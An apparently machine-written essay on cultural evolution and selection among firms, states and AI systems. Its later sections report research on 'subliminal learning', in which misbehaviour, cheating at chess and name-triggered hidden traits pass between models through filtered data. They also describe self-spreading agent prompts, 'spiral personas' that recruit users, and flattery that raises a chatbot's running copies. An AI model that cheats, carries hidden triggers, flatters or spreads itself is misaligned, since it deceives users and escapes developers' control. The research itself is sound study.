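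Experiments can separate selection from attraction by allowing only one at a time. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas did this with urban legends. When participants retold stories along a chain, the disgusting details survived better than the others, which is attraction in the narrow sense. When participants could only choose which stories to read and pass on, without altering them, they favoured the disgusting ones, which is selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi judge that selection had the larger effect, because mildly disgusting material disappeared completely only in the version with choice. Real cases usually mix the two. Some Facebook posts asked readers to copy and paste the text by hand, and researchers found changes in 11 per cent of copies. Some changes suited the copier's politics.

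Records of who copied whom are rare for organizations, so it would be useful to be able to tell selection from attraction by looking at a whole population. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, looked for such differences in simulations. They confirmed that attraction alone can make a population settle on a stable form, but found that the population gets there differently than it does under selection. Under selection, copies differed from their sources by about the same amount throughout and the population moved in small steps, whereas under attraction, copies differed greatly at first and hardly at all later, because changes shrank as the population neared the attractor. Selection also worked faster in populations of 1,000 than in populations of ten, since a larger population is more likely to contain a good version to copy, while size made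 no difference to attraction.

A historian could look for both signs in successive editions of hospital checklists, for example, but they would be suggestive at best. The simulations start far from the stable form and keep the attractor fixed, whereas laws and technology keep changing the attractors for real organizations.

### What imitation does to selection among organizations

Imitation can spread a successful practice through an industry without any firm closing or having offspring. It also makes firms more alike, so selection among them has less variation to act on.

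Suppose that half of an industry uses a better practice, and that the firms using it grow by 20 per cent a year while the others stay the same size. Growth alone raises the practice's share from 50 per cent to 67 per cent in four years. If half of the remaining firms also adopt it each year, the share reaches 98 per cent. Imitation accounts for about 38 of the 48 percentage points gained, and faster growth for only 10. Imitation also helps reduce the variance in the practice, which selection depends on, from 0.25 to about 0.02. Using the practice then gives a firm almost no advantage over its rivals, and competition acts on whatever differences remain.

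How much imitation weakens selection depends on what firms can copy and from whom. Secrecy, patents and the difficulty of copying something like a retail chain's warehouses all preserve differences between firms. Conformist copying makes the members of a group alike but keeps groups different from one another. Theories of cultural group selection rely on this result. If firms everywhere instead copy the most successful firm in the world, they all become alike.

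As with Bourrat's planets and ecosystems, whether imitation counts as selection depends on the choice of unit. Acerbi and Mesoudi imagine a person who has ideas X, Y and Z and a learner who picks up only X and Y. If people are the units, the learner is an altered copy, but if ideas are the units, X and Y were copied perfectly and Z was not copied at all. Both descriptions are correct, so being able to describe a change in firms as selection among practices is no evidence about what caused the change.

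### When is the practice really the unit of selection?

Calling a practice the unit of selection explains something when the pattern of copying affects which practice becomes common. Suppose some clinics use a checklist that prevents infections for reasons nobody understands. Patients prefer these clinics because fewer people fall ill there, and managers elsewhere imitate everything the popular clinics do. None of the managers knew what the checklist did, so their reasons don't explain why it was the one that spread. The explanation has to include how the checklist affected the clinics that used it and that other clinics copied them. If this explanation is right, a checklist with no such effect would spread less, unless popular clinics happened to use it.

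The case is different when every firm in an industry switches to a new, cheaper kind of light bulb because each manager can work out the saving from the price. Saying that the cheaper bulbs had higher fitness would only redescribe the managers' decisions, since they would have made the same choice if they had never heard of one another. The same is true when a new law makes every employer adopt the same form.

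Many cases lie in between, because managers choose deliberately but only among the practices they know about. *Cultural selection*, in the Cambridge Elements series, argues for such hybrid explanations. It holds that cultural adaptation does not require selection, and that human agency accounts for much of the adaptation when people refine a practice over time. Copying still matters if each manager improves on a version that no one could have designed alone.

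The claim also requires practices with traceable ancestors. If a company copied a rule from one competitor, the rule has a parent, and researchers can count the firms that later copied it from that company. A policy that a committee put together from twenty reports, two consultants and its own discussions has no such parent. Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that where there are too many parents there are no parents at all. He adds that people often influence one another back and forth, as when two colleagues revise a draft until neither's view can be called the ancestor of the other's. Fitness has no clear meaning in such cases, and studying how the people involved came to agree is more informative.

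These distinctions affect how easily people could stop a practice from spreading, whether it is a form of accounting or letting AI make decisions. If managers adopt it because each has worked out that it is profitable, changing its costs will change their decisions. If they copy it from successful firms without knowing whether it contributed to the success, better evidence about its effects might be enough to stop the copying.

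## Do states meet the conditions?

For most of history, losing a war could destroy a state, which is a reason to think natural selection acts on states. The reasons for doubt are that states are few, last a long time and mostly have nothing like offspring. Their history still offers centuries of evidence on how competitive pressure works, and Hendrycks expects such pressure to lead armies as well as companies to hand decisions to AI.

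### Variation and inheritance

States vary in almost everything a government does, from how it collects taxes to who commands the army. About 200 states exist today, far fewer than in the past. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe alone in 1500, and about 25 in 1900.

Most inheritance happens within a single state, as officials train their successors and keep the old files. Institutions can even outlast the state that set them up. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Peter Turchin describes how the Romans divided Gaul into about 300 districts that followed the territories of its tribes. These districts became counties under the Carolingian kings and bailiwicks under later ones. The Romans also grouped them into about 60 larger units, which roughly match the 40 provinces that France had on the eve of the Revolution. The Auvergne is still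 named after one of the tribes, the Arverni. Rivers and mountains may explain part of this continuity, because a ruler who drew boundaries from scratch might have put many of them in the same places.

Institutions also pass from empires to colonies. India and Nigeria kept much of English common law after independence, while Senegal and Ivory Coast kept codes derived from French law. When a state breaks up, its successors usually start with its laws, as the Czech Republic and Slovakia did in 1993. In these cases the offspring resemble their parent more than they resemble unrelated states, as Lewontin's 1985 wording requires.

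The number of offspring is a poor measure of a state's success. The Soviet Union left fifteen successor states when it collapsed, and Britain produced most of its offspring as it lost its empire. But a state that conquers its neighbours may grow for centuries without producing any. Survival and growth are better measures for states, as they are for firms.

### How often states die

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's page for her book *State Death*.

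Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on one of Fazal's articles, reports 50 state deaths between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violent. The article counts only states that had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic recognition, so it omits many of the small kingdoms that European empires absorbed.

One death every three years among some 65 states is a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year, compared with about 8 per cent for Phillips's law firms. If states without a certain institution died at 0.5 per cent a year and states with it never died, the institution would take about 430 years to spread from a tenth of all states to half of them. Any institution that spread across the world in a few decades must have spread mainly in some other way.

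Elimination must also fall mainly on badly governed states if it is to improve institutions. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the territory first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. She also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. The added risk to buffer states comes largely from their location, so many of these deaths reveal little about how well the states governed themselves.

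Violent state death virtually ceased after 1945, though North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is probably an exception. *what's the difference?* (2022), an article on the decline of conquest, quotes Fazal's observation that voluntary unions, such as those of Germany and Yemen, and voluntary break-ups, such as those of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, have far outnumbered violent deaths. Fazal attributes the decline in violent deaths partly to a norm against conquest, which the Covenant of the League of Nations first set out and the United States later helped to enforce. She considers Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the most severe test of this norm since the Second World War. Before the invasion, she had warned that violent state death might become common again if American power or preferences changed.

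While the norm against conquest holds, selection by elimination is weak. A government can fail for decades and the state will still keep its borders and its seat at the United Nations. A prosperous neighbour can grow richer, but it can't take over the failing state's territory as a successful shop takes over a failing shop's customers. People can still emigrate and regions can still secede, so some competition remains. But if states are the units, most institutional change since 1945 falls under the transmission term of the Price equation, because it happened within states that survived.

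### War, trade and the sovereign state

Tilly is the best-known advocate of the view that war built the European state. On this account, as armies grew larger and more expensive, rulers needed more tax and hired officials to assess and collect it, which made the next war easier to pay for. Rulers who could not raise enough money risked losing territory to those who could. The account therefore combines adaptation by rulers who built tax offices with selection against those who did not.

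Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, accepts that war enlarged governments but asks why one kind of state prevailed. In the early fourteenth century, Europe had three promising new forms of government:

- The sovereign territorial state, such as France, had fixed borders and a ruler who recognized no higher authority.
- The city-state, such as Venice, had borders but only loose control over the towns it had absorbed. About a dozen city-states had gradually taken over the 200 to 300 independent communes of northern Italy.
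- The city-league had neither borders nor a sovereign. The main example is the Hansa, an association of trading towns in northern Europe.

The city-based forms did well at first, but by about 1650 both had declined. Spruyt attributes this mainly to their inability to control their own members. The Hansa could negotiate a treaty, but each town decided whether to ratify it. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, but the league still insisted that England owed them the treaty's concessions. English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns to learn which ships could claim Hanseatic privileges. The league refused, fearing that England would make separate deals with individual towns. The league also could not make all its towns support its wars, although it could punish a business partnership with an outsider by the loss of two fingers.

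City-states kept their treaties better, since the dominant city spoke for the rest, but they were slow to unify their economies. Guilds, nobles and subject towns kept their own legal authority, and most Italian weights and measures were not standardized until the eighteenth century. Sovereign rulers were more successful at standardizing coinage and law, which made trade cheaper and gave them more resources for war.

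Spruyt describes several processes happening at once. Territorial states gradually took control of Hanseatic towns, which he calls a "Darwinian" process. Other towns left the league for the protection of a territorial ruler, or set themselves up as small states. German princes copied the administration of territorial states, and Italian reformers looked to Frederick the Great's Prussia and Catherine the Great's Russia as models.

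Recognition by other states mattered too. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognize the Hansa but allowed Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck to take part individually. If strength had decided the matter, the league would have had a better claim than any of its towns. According to its publisher, Spruyt's book, *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, rejects the claim that sovereign states won through size and military power. The article allows war a larger role, since it treats unity and an integrated economy as prerequisites for military success. An institution that makes trade cheaper will usually also make an army easier to pay for, so it may be impossible to separate the two advantages in the historical record.

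Kenneth Waltz distinguished two of these pressures in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Under competition, states that fall behind suffer for it, so others adopt the methods of the most successful. Waltz's example is the Prussian general staff, which the major continental powers and Japan imitated after Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Under socialization, states conform to what other states expect of them. Leon Trotsky, the first Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close his office, but within a few years Soviet diplomats were attending conferences as other states' diplomats did.

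Both pressures make states more alike without requiring any state to die. Waltz's competition resembles the success bias in models of cultural evolution. France lost a war and some territory in 1871, but it survived and reformed its army. Change of this kind is a serious problem for accounts that explain modern institutions by the elimination of states that lacked them.

Conquerors and occupiers have also imposed institutions. Colonial law spread this way, and American officials drafted Japan's constitution during the occupation after 1945. This can look like selection because the spread of an institution depends on the military success of the state imposing it, but the victor chooses what to impose and need not choose its own institutions. The American draft gave Japan a prime minister answerable to parliament rather than an American-style president.

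### Cultural group selection

Some anthropologists think competition between societies also explains why people cooperate with strangers. According to the theory of cultural group selection, societies differ in their norms, and norms that help a society compete spread at the expense of others. Darwin suggested something similar about tribes in *The Descent of Man*. Richerson and colleagues (2016) defend the theory in *Cultural Group Selection Plays an Essential Role in Explaining Human Cooperation* by asking, in effect, whether Lewontin's conditions hold for societies. They acknowledge that nobody can yet say precisely how much of human cooperation the theory explains, compared with rival explanations such as reciprocity and help for relatives.

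The speed of the process depends on how often groups disappear. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records of small societies in New Guinea to estimate that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups went extinct in each generation, depending on the region. They concluded that a trait that benefits groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way.

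A calculation shows why the estimate is a minimum. Suppose that only groups without a helpful norm die out, surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers, and a generation lasts 25 years. The norm then takes about 600 years to spread from 1 per cent of groups to 99 per cent at the highest extinction rate, and about 14,000 years at the lowest. If some groups die for reasons unrelated to the norm, it takes longer. Group extinction might therefore help explain the rise of large societies over several thousand years, but it is too slow to explain changes within a century or two.

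An old objection to group selection is that migrants carry their norms with them and make groups alike. In models with complete mixing in every generation, no lasting differences remain for selection to act on. Boyd and Richerson reply that conformity and the fear of punishment can keep groups different despite a good deal of migration, provided that newcomers adopt local norms quickly relative to the rate at which they arrive. Such quick adoption may be more realistic for customs that neighbours enforce than for beliefs held in private.

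Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016), in a commentary on Richerson's article, object that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits. Their example is religious syncretism, in which people combine a new religion with their old one. A group's greater success does not explain why its neighbours adopted, say, its festivals but not its marriage rules. The objection also applies to states. Japan adopted Prussia's staff system but not the rest of Prussian society, so the unit that spread was much smaller than a state.

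### A model of war and empire

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested selection among states with a computer simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They wanted to explain the spread of "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions that help very large societies hold together but burden the smaller groups within them. One example is professional bureaucracy, which a province pays for while much of the benefit goes to the empire.

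The model divides the land into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and works as follows:

1. Each farming square starts as an independent state. It has a list of ultrasocial traits, each either present or absent.
2. Squares gain traits by chance but lose them much more easily, so the traits stay rare if nothing else happens.
3. States attack neighbouring squares. Larger states and states with more ultrasocial traits are more likely to win.
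4. A conquered square may take on the victor's traits. This is more likely if the attacker has more military technology, and less likely at high elevations.
5. Military technology, which stands for such things as chariots and cavalry, starts next to the Eurasian steppe and spreads outwards.

Turchin and colleagues then compared the simulated empires with historical maps of states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. For each of 2,647 farming squares, they measured how often it belonged to such a state in each of three 1,000-year periods, which gave 7,941 data points. The model explained 65 per cent of the variance, but only 16 per cent when they removed the effect of spreading military technology. The model also lost almost all of its accuracy when they started the technology in random places.

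These results are good evidence that nearness to the steppe mattered. A separate statistical analysis supports this: distance from the steppe was the best predictor of where large states formed. The evidence that selection spread cooperative institutions is weaker, because the historical maps show only where large states were, not what norms they had. Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, objects that the program's "ultrasocial traits" could represent any resource that makes a state powerful, and its "warfare" any process by which states gain territory. He also argues that war chariots in the Near East at first spread because elites wanted them for prestige, and only later became important in battle.

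Turchin and colleagues replied that ultrasocial traits differ from ordinary resources because they burden smaller groups, and that simplicity is an advantage when a model predicts the data. The first reply is somewhat persuasive, since traits in the model do tend to disappear without war. The second does not address Thomas's main complaint, that they had not compared their model with a serious rival. Switching off parts of a model shows which parts it needs to fit the data, but a different model might fit equally well without them.

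James Bennett built such a rival model in *Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (2016). It has no ultrasocial traits, and all its states are equally competent. A state expands until distance or a strong neighbour stops it. Its warrior elite keeps growing, competes for a fixed amount of wealth and eventually splits the state in a civil war. Each half then has its own centre and can reach land that the old state could not. Bennett reports in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) that this model accounted for 60 per cent of the spatial variance over the three millennia, nearly as much as Turchin's model did in its best result.

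States in Bennett's model come closer to reproducing than most real states do, because each civil war splits one state into two. But the two new states inherit no advantage that other states lack, so selection has no institutional differences to act on. The model therefore fits the map of large states almost as well without selection for better institutions as with it.

Bennett found other faults in the 2013 model. It generated thousands of tiny, short-lived states that do not appear in the historical record, and it did not reproduce the sharp increase in the size of states after 600 BCE. His own earlier model missed several of the largest empires, including Rome. In his 2022 version, the threat from mounted nomads leads nearby farming states to make their armies more efficient, and very large states form as a result. His work supports Turchin's claim about steppe warfare but casts doubt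 on the need for ultrasocial traits.

Turchin defends a broader version of his theory in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025). In a generally favourable essay on the book, *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), Scheidel points to the Inca empire as a hard case, because the Incas built a vast and diverse state without horses. He adds that the presence of llamas does little to explain this.

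### States, institutions or ways of fighting?

The state is a good interactor because it wins or loses a war as a whole, and defeat affects all of its institutions together. But it is a weak unit of selection in its own right, for much the same reasons as the firm. Few states have offspring, those that do often produce them by breaking up, and state deaths have been too rare since 1816 to account for rapid change.

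Some institutions meet the conditions better than states do. Many Hanseatic towns took their legal code from Lübeck, and others took theirs from Magdeburg or Hamburg. A written code can have many copies, each with a known parent, and a town can adopt one without anyone founding or destroying a state. Sovereignty is harder to treat this way. Rulers pieced it together from many sources over several centuries, and it was advantageous partly because other rulers already had it.

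Military practices are the best candidate of the three. A general can see which army won, enemies have an urgent reason to copy the winner's practices, and those practices can directly affect the result. Historians can also follow a practice from one state to another, as Turchin, Currie and Turner (2016) did in *Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare*. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of military technology over almost 10,000 years, found that world population, connections between regions and enabling inventions such as ironworking strongly predicted change. It found no major role for the population, territory and sophistication of individual states. This would be expected if military technology develops across a whole network of states that copy one another.

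The study relies on Seshat, a database of past societies. So do six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity that *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counted, so a mistake in the database could affect much of the field. If the chariots spread through prestige, as Thomas argues, even a weapon can become common before it helps anyone win a war. Generals who can work out why a weapon is useful can also adopt it without selection.

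A military practice can spread through the world's armies while every state survives. Since 1945, practices have usually spread this way. Governments adopt a weapon because a rival has it, an ally supplies it, or their own officers expect to need it. Military pressure to adopt AI would work mainly through such decisions, which depend on what governments believe about their rivals and what agreements they can reach with them.

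## What is copied when an AI system spreads: weights, prompts, products or practices?

If an army lets software choose targets because its enemy does, and writes that software itself, it has copied a practice but no AI system. A hospital that downloads a free model to summarize patients' records has an exact copy of the weights, but may use them in a way that nobody else does. AI spreads in both cases, but only the hospital makes another copy of an existing model. There are at least five candidates for what gets copied, one of which includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message.

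| Candidate | What passes on | How accurately | Who triggers the copying | Do differences cause success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file of numbers | Exactly, unless someone trains the copy further | The developer, or anyone who can download the file | Often, but copies of the same file do not differ |
| System prompt, memory and tools | Text and program code | Exactly, though another model may respond differently | Developers, users and sometimes the AI itself | Sometimes, and changing one line is an easy test |
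| Training recipe and data | Code, data sets and know-how | Well within a company, partly between companies | Engineers, and rivals who read papers or hire staff | Probably, but testing it means training another model |
| Product line or developer | Brand, customers, contracts and staff | It mostly grows and rarely reproduces | Managers and investors | Yes, mixed with price, funding and luck |
| Practice of relying on AI | A habit or rule about what to hand over | Loosely, because people adapt it | Users and managers who imitate others | Not always, since people also copy for prestige |

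### Why exact copies evolve poorly

Weights are copied more accurately than any gene. A company can run the same file on thousands of machines, and it will run more copies of a model that attracts more customers, so the more popular of two competing models gains a larger share of all running copies. But this only sorts among models that developers have already made, because copies of one model are identical and selection needs differences to act on. If the developer then trains a successor from random starting weights, the old weights have no descendants, however popular the model was.

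Copying errors could supply variation, but random errors usually do damage. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, showed this with tiny language models of 10,761 weights. Each model wrote a short program that copied the model's weights with random changes. The program also contained rules for playing a simple game, and models with better rules left more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Among models that could still reproduce, the average score rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage to the copying program accumulated. In twelve other populations, a mutation disabled the line that changed the weights. Models with this mutation took over because none of their offspring were broken, and those populations stopped evolving.

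Another of Hintze's designs did much better. Each model passed on a text from which its offspring learned everything, and variation mainly affected the rules of the game. A single lineage reached perfect rules in 107 steps. Commercial models are millions of times larger than these, and developers rarely improve a model by changing its weights at random. The experiments still show that very accurate copying can prevent evolution, and that useful variation must leave the parts that do the copying intact.

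### What fine-tuning, merging and distillation pass on

In fine-tuning, a developer continues to train a copy of an existing model on new data. The copy keeps most of what the parent could do and gains a change that the developer chose. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a cheap and common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces each table of weights W₀ with

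W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training leaves W₀ unchanged and adjusts only B and A, two much smaller tables. The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α sets the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. The offspring is therefore an exact copy of its parent plus a small file, which anyone who has the parent can copy separately.

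Whether such changes accumulate depends on which model each round of fine-tuning starts from. Engineers who fine-tune last year's fine-tuned model build on its improvements, but those who return to the same original model every year keep only the improvements they saved in their data or methods.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. It usually works best when the models are fine-tuned versions of the same parent, because the corresponding weights then do similar jobs. A model merged from two others has two parents, as an animal does, and can combine a skill from each. But averaging reduces variation. If developers paired models at random and every trait of the merged model fell halfway between its parents', each round would halve the variance, and about 3 per cent of the original variance would remain after five rounds. Continued evolution by merging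 therefore needs a supply of newly fine-tuned models.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student inherits the teacher's behaviour but need not share its weights, so a company can distil a rival's model from its answers. In terms of cultural evolution, this is horizontal transmission.

Distillation can lose much of what the teacher model learned. Hintze trained a student on 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of text generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a small published model. The student had the same structure as its teacher but random starting weights. It almost perfectly reproduced a short program that the teacher had memorised, but recovered only about a third of the teacher's advantage over guessing on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was more likely to keep facts that the teacher predicted with high confidence. Hintze expects each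 further generation to lose more, as chains of learners drift towards what is easy for them to learn. Commercial developers usually distil into students already trained on other text, so these students start with much more knowledge, but less of it comes from the teacher.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can inherit a trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. According to van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, the experiments worked as follows:

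1. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait. For example, they told it to love a certain animal, or fine-tuned it to behave badly.
2. The teacher produced unrelated material, such as number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning.
3. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned a student on the rest, and a control student on similar material from a model without the trait.
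5. They asked both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal was.

Students picked up both the preferences and the bad behaviour, but only when they were related to the teacher. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A likely reason is that related models use the same weights for the same purposes, so an adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also shifts its other behaviour towards the teacher's.

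Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with freely available models and confirmed the main result. They also tested new traits. A Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control, although a statistical test could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control's (it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50). But students trained on the numbers of a teacher with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

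Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 9 per cent of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt. They could test only open models, because OpenAI does not reveal how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud's team found the effect most reliably.

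Dubiński and colleagues have since transmitted more complex traits:

| Trait | Student before training, or control case | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Cheating in a chess game it cannot otherwise win | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 0.0% (men's names) | 23.5% | Trained to do so |

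These results show that the hidden trait can be a skill, or a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. They do not resolve Nief's objection, because all of these students were trained with LoRA.

The student may also acquire a trait that is only similar to its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers with 30 different favourite colours and found that a student sometimes moved further towards a similar colour than towards its teacher's. This resembles Claidière's grid for cultural change, in which one type can produce another. A shared base model is not always necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between unrelated models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on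 its own answers still acquired a trait through the scores that another model gave those answers.

These experiments matter for Lewontin's conditions because they show that offspring can resemble a parent in ways that nobody intended or can see in the data. But training passes on these traits less faithfully than copying a file would. The best letter-counting student gained 32.5 percentage points, 48 per cent of its teacher's gain of 67.9. If each generation kept the same share, only about 5 per cent of the original gain would remain after four generations. A hidden trait would persist for long only if it kept helping the models that have it or kept arising anew.

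### Prompts and the characters they produce

Text is much easier to vary than weights. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax points out that a small set of text files defines an agent such as OpenClaw, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Such an agent could spread by copying these files and renting access to a model, which is far easier than copying the model itself. A changed sentence passes to every later copy, so prompts can provide both accurate inheritance and plentiful variation. The behaviour they produce is less stable than the text, because a new model may respond to the same sentence differently.

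The text that is copied is distinct from the character it produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the assistant that users meet as one of many characters a model can play. *Persona Parasitology* applies a similar distinction to "spiral personas", chatbot characters that encourage users to post texts that bring out the same character in other chatbots. It argues that the replicator is the pattern in the text and that the character is only a symptom. A friendly and sincere character could therefore help spread a pattern that harms its users.

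The essay predicts that how much a pattern harms its user will depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long relationship with one user does better if the user stays well, much as the myxoma virus did better in living rabbits. A pattern that spreads when developers train new models on old web pages needs the user only until the text is online. These predictions come from an analogy with parasites, and the essay contains no measurements of how fast any pattern spreads. According to the essay, such patterns can also mix freely, which would make their lineages hard to follow.

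### Recipes connect models that share no weights

A successor trained from scratch can still resemble its predecessor because engineers reuse the code, data and methods that worked. A training recipe is a routine in Nelson and Winter's sense, but much of it is stored in files, so it survives staff changes better than most routines.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the units of selection and allows inheritance through weights, design, recipe or data. In one of its experiments, each small model's recipe set the share of its training text that contained code with brackets. Recipes had more descendants if their models were better at telling correctly bracketed code from scrambled code. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. According to the paper, its assumptions suit controlled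 populations like this one better than the commercial market, where customers' demands change and engineers redesign models deliberately.

The differences that matter are also hardest to identify in recipes. A developer may change the data, the model's size and the training method at once, and find that the new model sells well. Repeating the training with one change at a time would show which changes mattered, but each repetition is very expensive for a large model. Engineers may therefore copy useless features along with useful ones, as people did when they copied every action of a successful demonstrator.

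### A coding agent in the market

Suppose a company sells an agent that fixes bugs in customers' software. The agent consists of a model, a system prompt, tools for reading files and running tests, and a screen where customers approve changes. Customers judge the whole agent by how many bugs it fixes for the price and don't choose the weights or the prompt separately, so the deployed agent is the interactor.

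If the agent sells well, several kinds of copying follow. The company runs the agent's weights on more machines and reuses its prompt and training recipe in the next version. Rivals imitate its tools and, if the contract and the law allow, train their own models on its answers. Managers elsewhere hear that the agent saves time and start giving similar work to whichever agent they already have. The company earns the revenue, and the customer's manager may get credit for faster repairs. The model gets no payment, but its fitness depends only on how many copies of it are running, and that number rises.

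Now suppose the agent succeeded because its tools made it run the tests before it submitted a repair. The weights multiplied too, but only because they were in the same product. The company could test this by giving some customers the old tools with the same model, and others the new tools with a different model. If it then replaces the model with one trained from scratch, the old weights stop spreading while the tools, the product and the customers' habits continue.

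### When the candidates conflict

A trait can help one of these candidates and harm another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subscribers pay $20 a month for a chatbot and that each conversation costs the developer 5 cents. A subscriber who has 100 conversations a month brings in $15 after this cost. If the model's flattery keeps subscribers from leaving and raises their use to 500 conversations a month, five times as many copies of the model have to run, but the developer loses $5 a month on each subscriber. The flattery raises the model's fitness, measured in running copies, but lowers the developer's profits and may also bring lawsuits.

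Distillation can spread a model's behaviour while its developer loses customers. If the model's answers are easy to learn from, rival companies may use them to train many models of their own. The practice of relying on AI can also spread while every supplier loses money, if customers switch to the cheapest model each month and prices fall too low to cover development costs.

The outcome depends on which candidate unit changes faster and who can stop the copying. The developer of the flattering chatbot can rewrite the system prompt within hours or withdraw the model, so the model, like a liver cell, has little scope to evolve against the larger unit. Once the weights are public, or users are passing a prompt around, the developer can no longer stop the copying.

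### Could a person and an AI become one inherited unit?

The biologist Paul Rainey has proposed a further candidate, made up of a human and an AI together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he compares this with the origin of complex cells, in which two independent microbes came to reproduce as one. His proposal requires the following:

- Everyone has a personal AI device, whose programs adapt to the person who uses it.
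- When people have children, a law or custom ensures that the contents of the parents' devices pass to the children's devices.
- The way a person and a device interact affects how many children the person has.

If children received both their genes and their programs from the same parents, the pairs of person and program would vary, differ in success and resemble their parent pairs. The device running the program would not have to reproduce by itself. Selection could then favour people and programs that work well together, and eventually make each depend on the other.

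Rainey uses an experiment on bacteria to support the idea that outside rules can create a unit of selection. His colleagues mixed red and green strains in 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. The faster-growing green strain took over everywhere when they chose wells at random, but both strains survived through 35 rounds when they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture. Choosing wells by their mixture therefore made selection act on whole communities, although the bacteria had not evolved any way of reproducing together.

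Rainey's later article, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), adds two other routes. Large AI systems that persist without reproducing could change which people have more children, but this would not by itself create a joint unit. AI systems that reproduce independently could form partnerships with people, as separate species do. The article also suggests that companies could start to reproduce if they stored their routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. Someone could then copy the system to a new place and recruit staff around it, giving firms the offspring they now lack. People might keep their jobs only if they followed the system's routines. Rainey warns that the partner that starts such a union need not control it. For example, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell's energy, lost most of its genes.

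Rainey called the human–AI transition "imminently realizable" in 2023. That may be true of the rules, but adaptation would be slow. Even a joint trait that gave people 20 per cent more children would take more than six centuries to go from rare to common. A child who switches to a friend's AI also breaks the link between human and AI inheritance, just as migration makes groups alike. Families already pass on some accounts and settings through their devices, but they replace the devices every few years and get most of their software from companies. A company–AI transition looks more plausible in the near term, because a business could copy its AI system many times within one human generation.

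### The best candidate for each kind of success

There is no single replicator for AI, because the best candidate depends on which success needs explaining:

- **More running copies of one model than of another:** the weights.
- **Traits that persist through a developer's successive models:** the recipe and data, together with the weights if each model is a fine-tuned version of the last.
- **Behaviour that passes from one developer's models to another's:** the outputs that rivals use as training data.
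- **An agent's character or method that spreads among users:** the prompt and memory files.
- **The growth of an AI company:** the product line, as an interactor that carries the company's routines.
- **Decisions that people hand over to AI:** the practice of relying on it.

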